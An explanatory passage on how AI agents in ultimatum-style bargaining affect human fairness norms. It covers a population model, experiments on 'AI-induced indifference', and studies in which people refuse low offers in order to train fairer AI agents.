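Qian and colleagues suggest that norms may change once people bargain with AI regularly. People might demand more from models that concede easily, or become less fair after dealing with agents that press every advantage. Their experiment could not test this because none of its groups included both people and AI.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) explores the question with a mathematical model of 100 human proposers and 100 human responders. Proposers offer either 50 or 10 per cent of the pie, and responders either insist on 50 or settle for 10. People tend to copy players in their own role who earn more. The model also includes AI agents that always behave fairly.

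AI responders that refuse low offers have more effect than AI proposers that always offer half. With M strict AI responders and 100 people who would accept anything, a low offer earns the proposer an average of

0.9 × 100/(100 + M)

A fair offer always earns 0.5, so it is the better choice once M is above 80. Song and colleagues report that about 58 AI responders were enough when people almost always copied the more successful player. The exact number deserves little weight, because the model allows only two offers and uses no data from human players.

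Generous AI proposers give human responders no reason to be strict. A lenient responder gets the same fair offers as a strict one, and also earns something from low offers. Song and colleagues got better results with an AI proposer that is given each responder's minimum in advance and offers half only to those who insist on it. About eight of these proposers were enough in the same setting, because strict responders now earned more than lenient ones. A selfish proposer with the same information would make the same offers, so in this model even exploitative proposers can lead people to demand more.

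*AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 participants. People who had received an unfair division from an AI were less likely than people who had received one from a person to punish an unfair human in a later, unrelated decision. They also blamed the AI less, which seems to have reduced their desire to punish injustice afterwards. If the effect lasts, greedy AI agents could also weaken the enforcement of fairness between people.

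### Refusals meant as lessons

People may also change their behaviour because they know an AI will learn from it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 offers of 1 to 6 dollars out of 10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other participants. The researchers told roughly half the participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

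Those participants refused offers of 1 to 3 dollars more often than the others. Whether the offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference, perhaps because both appeared only as simple icons on a screen.

Refusing a low offer cost participants little. They received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down 3 dollars cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or 0.6 cents on average. Refusing all twelve low offers would have cost about 5 cents. The later session promised 15 per cent, so an AI that had learned to offer 5 dollars instead of 2 would have been worth an extra 45 cents. Even a selfish participant could have thought refusing low offers was a good investment.

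A second experiment, with more than 330 people, tested that explanation. One group was told that the AI they were training would play only against other people. They refused low offers about as often as participants who expected to play against it themselves, and both groups refused more than people who were told nothing about training. Direct self-interest therefore cannot be the whole motive. Treiman and colleagues note that participants may still have hoped that others would do the same for them, and that higher stakes might change the result. The training groups also saw a webcam icon in every round, so some may have refused more because they felt watched.

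*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift in five studies. Participants who had earlier trained an AI continued to refuse more offers when they played again, even after hearing that their answers would no longer train one.

A small change in how often people refuse offers can alter what an agent learns. Suppose that 95 per cent of people accept an offer of 4 out of 10, and that 85 per cent would normally accept 3. Offering 3 then earns the proposer 7 × 0.85 = 5.95 on average, and offering 4 earns 6 × 0.95 = 5.70, so a self-interested agent learns to offer 3. If people who want to teach the agent accept 3 only 75 per cent of the time, that offer earns 5.25 and the agent learns to offer 4.

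Whether those refusals distort the data depends on what the developer wants to use it for. They poorly predict how customers will respond when they are not thinking about training. But they may be a better guide to how people want the agent to behave, since the participants gave up a little money to influence it. The refusals' effect on the agent also depends on the training method. An agent that learns a best response to them learns to make more generous offers, whereas one that imitates the responders learns to refuse more readily, which the participants may not have intended.

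A developer could estimate the size of the effect by collecting some answers from people who have heard nothing about training, as Treiman and colleagues did. The people would have to be newcomers, because those who have trained an AI before may still refuse offers out of habit.
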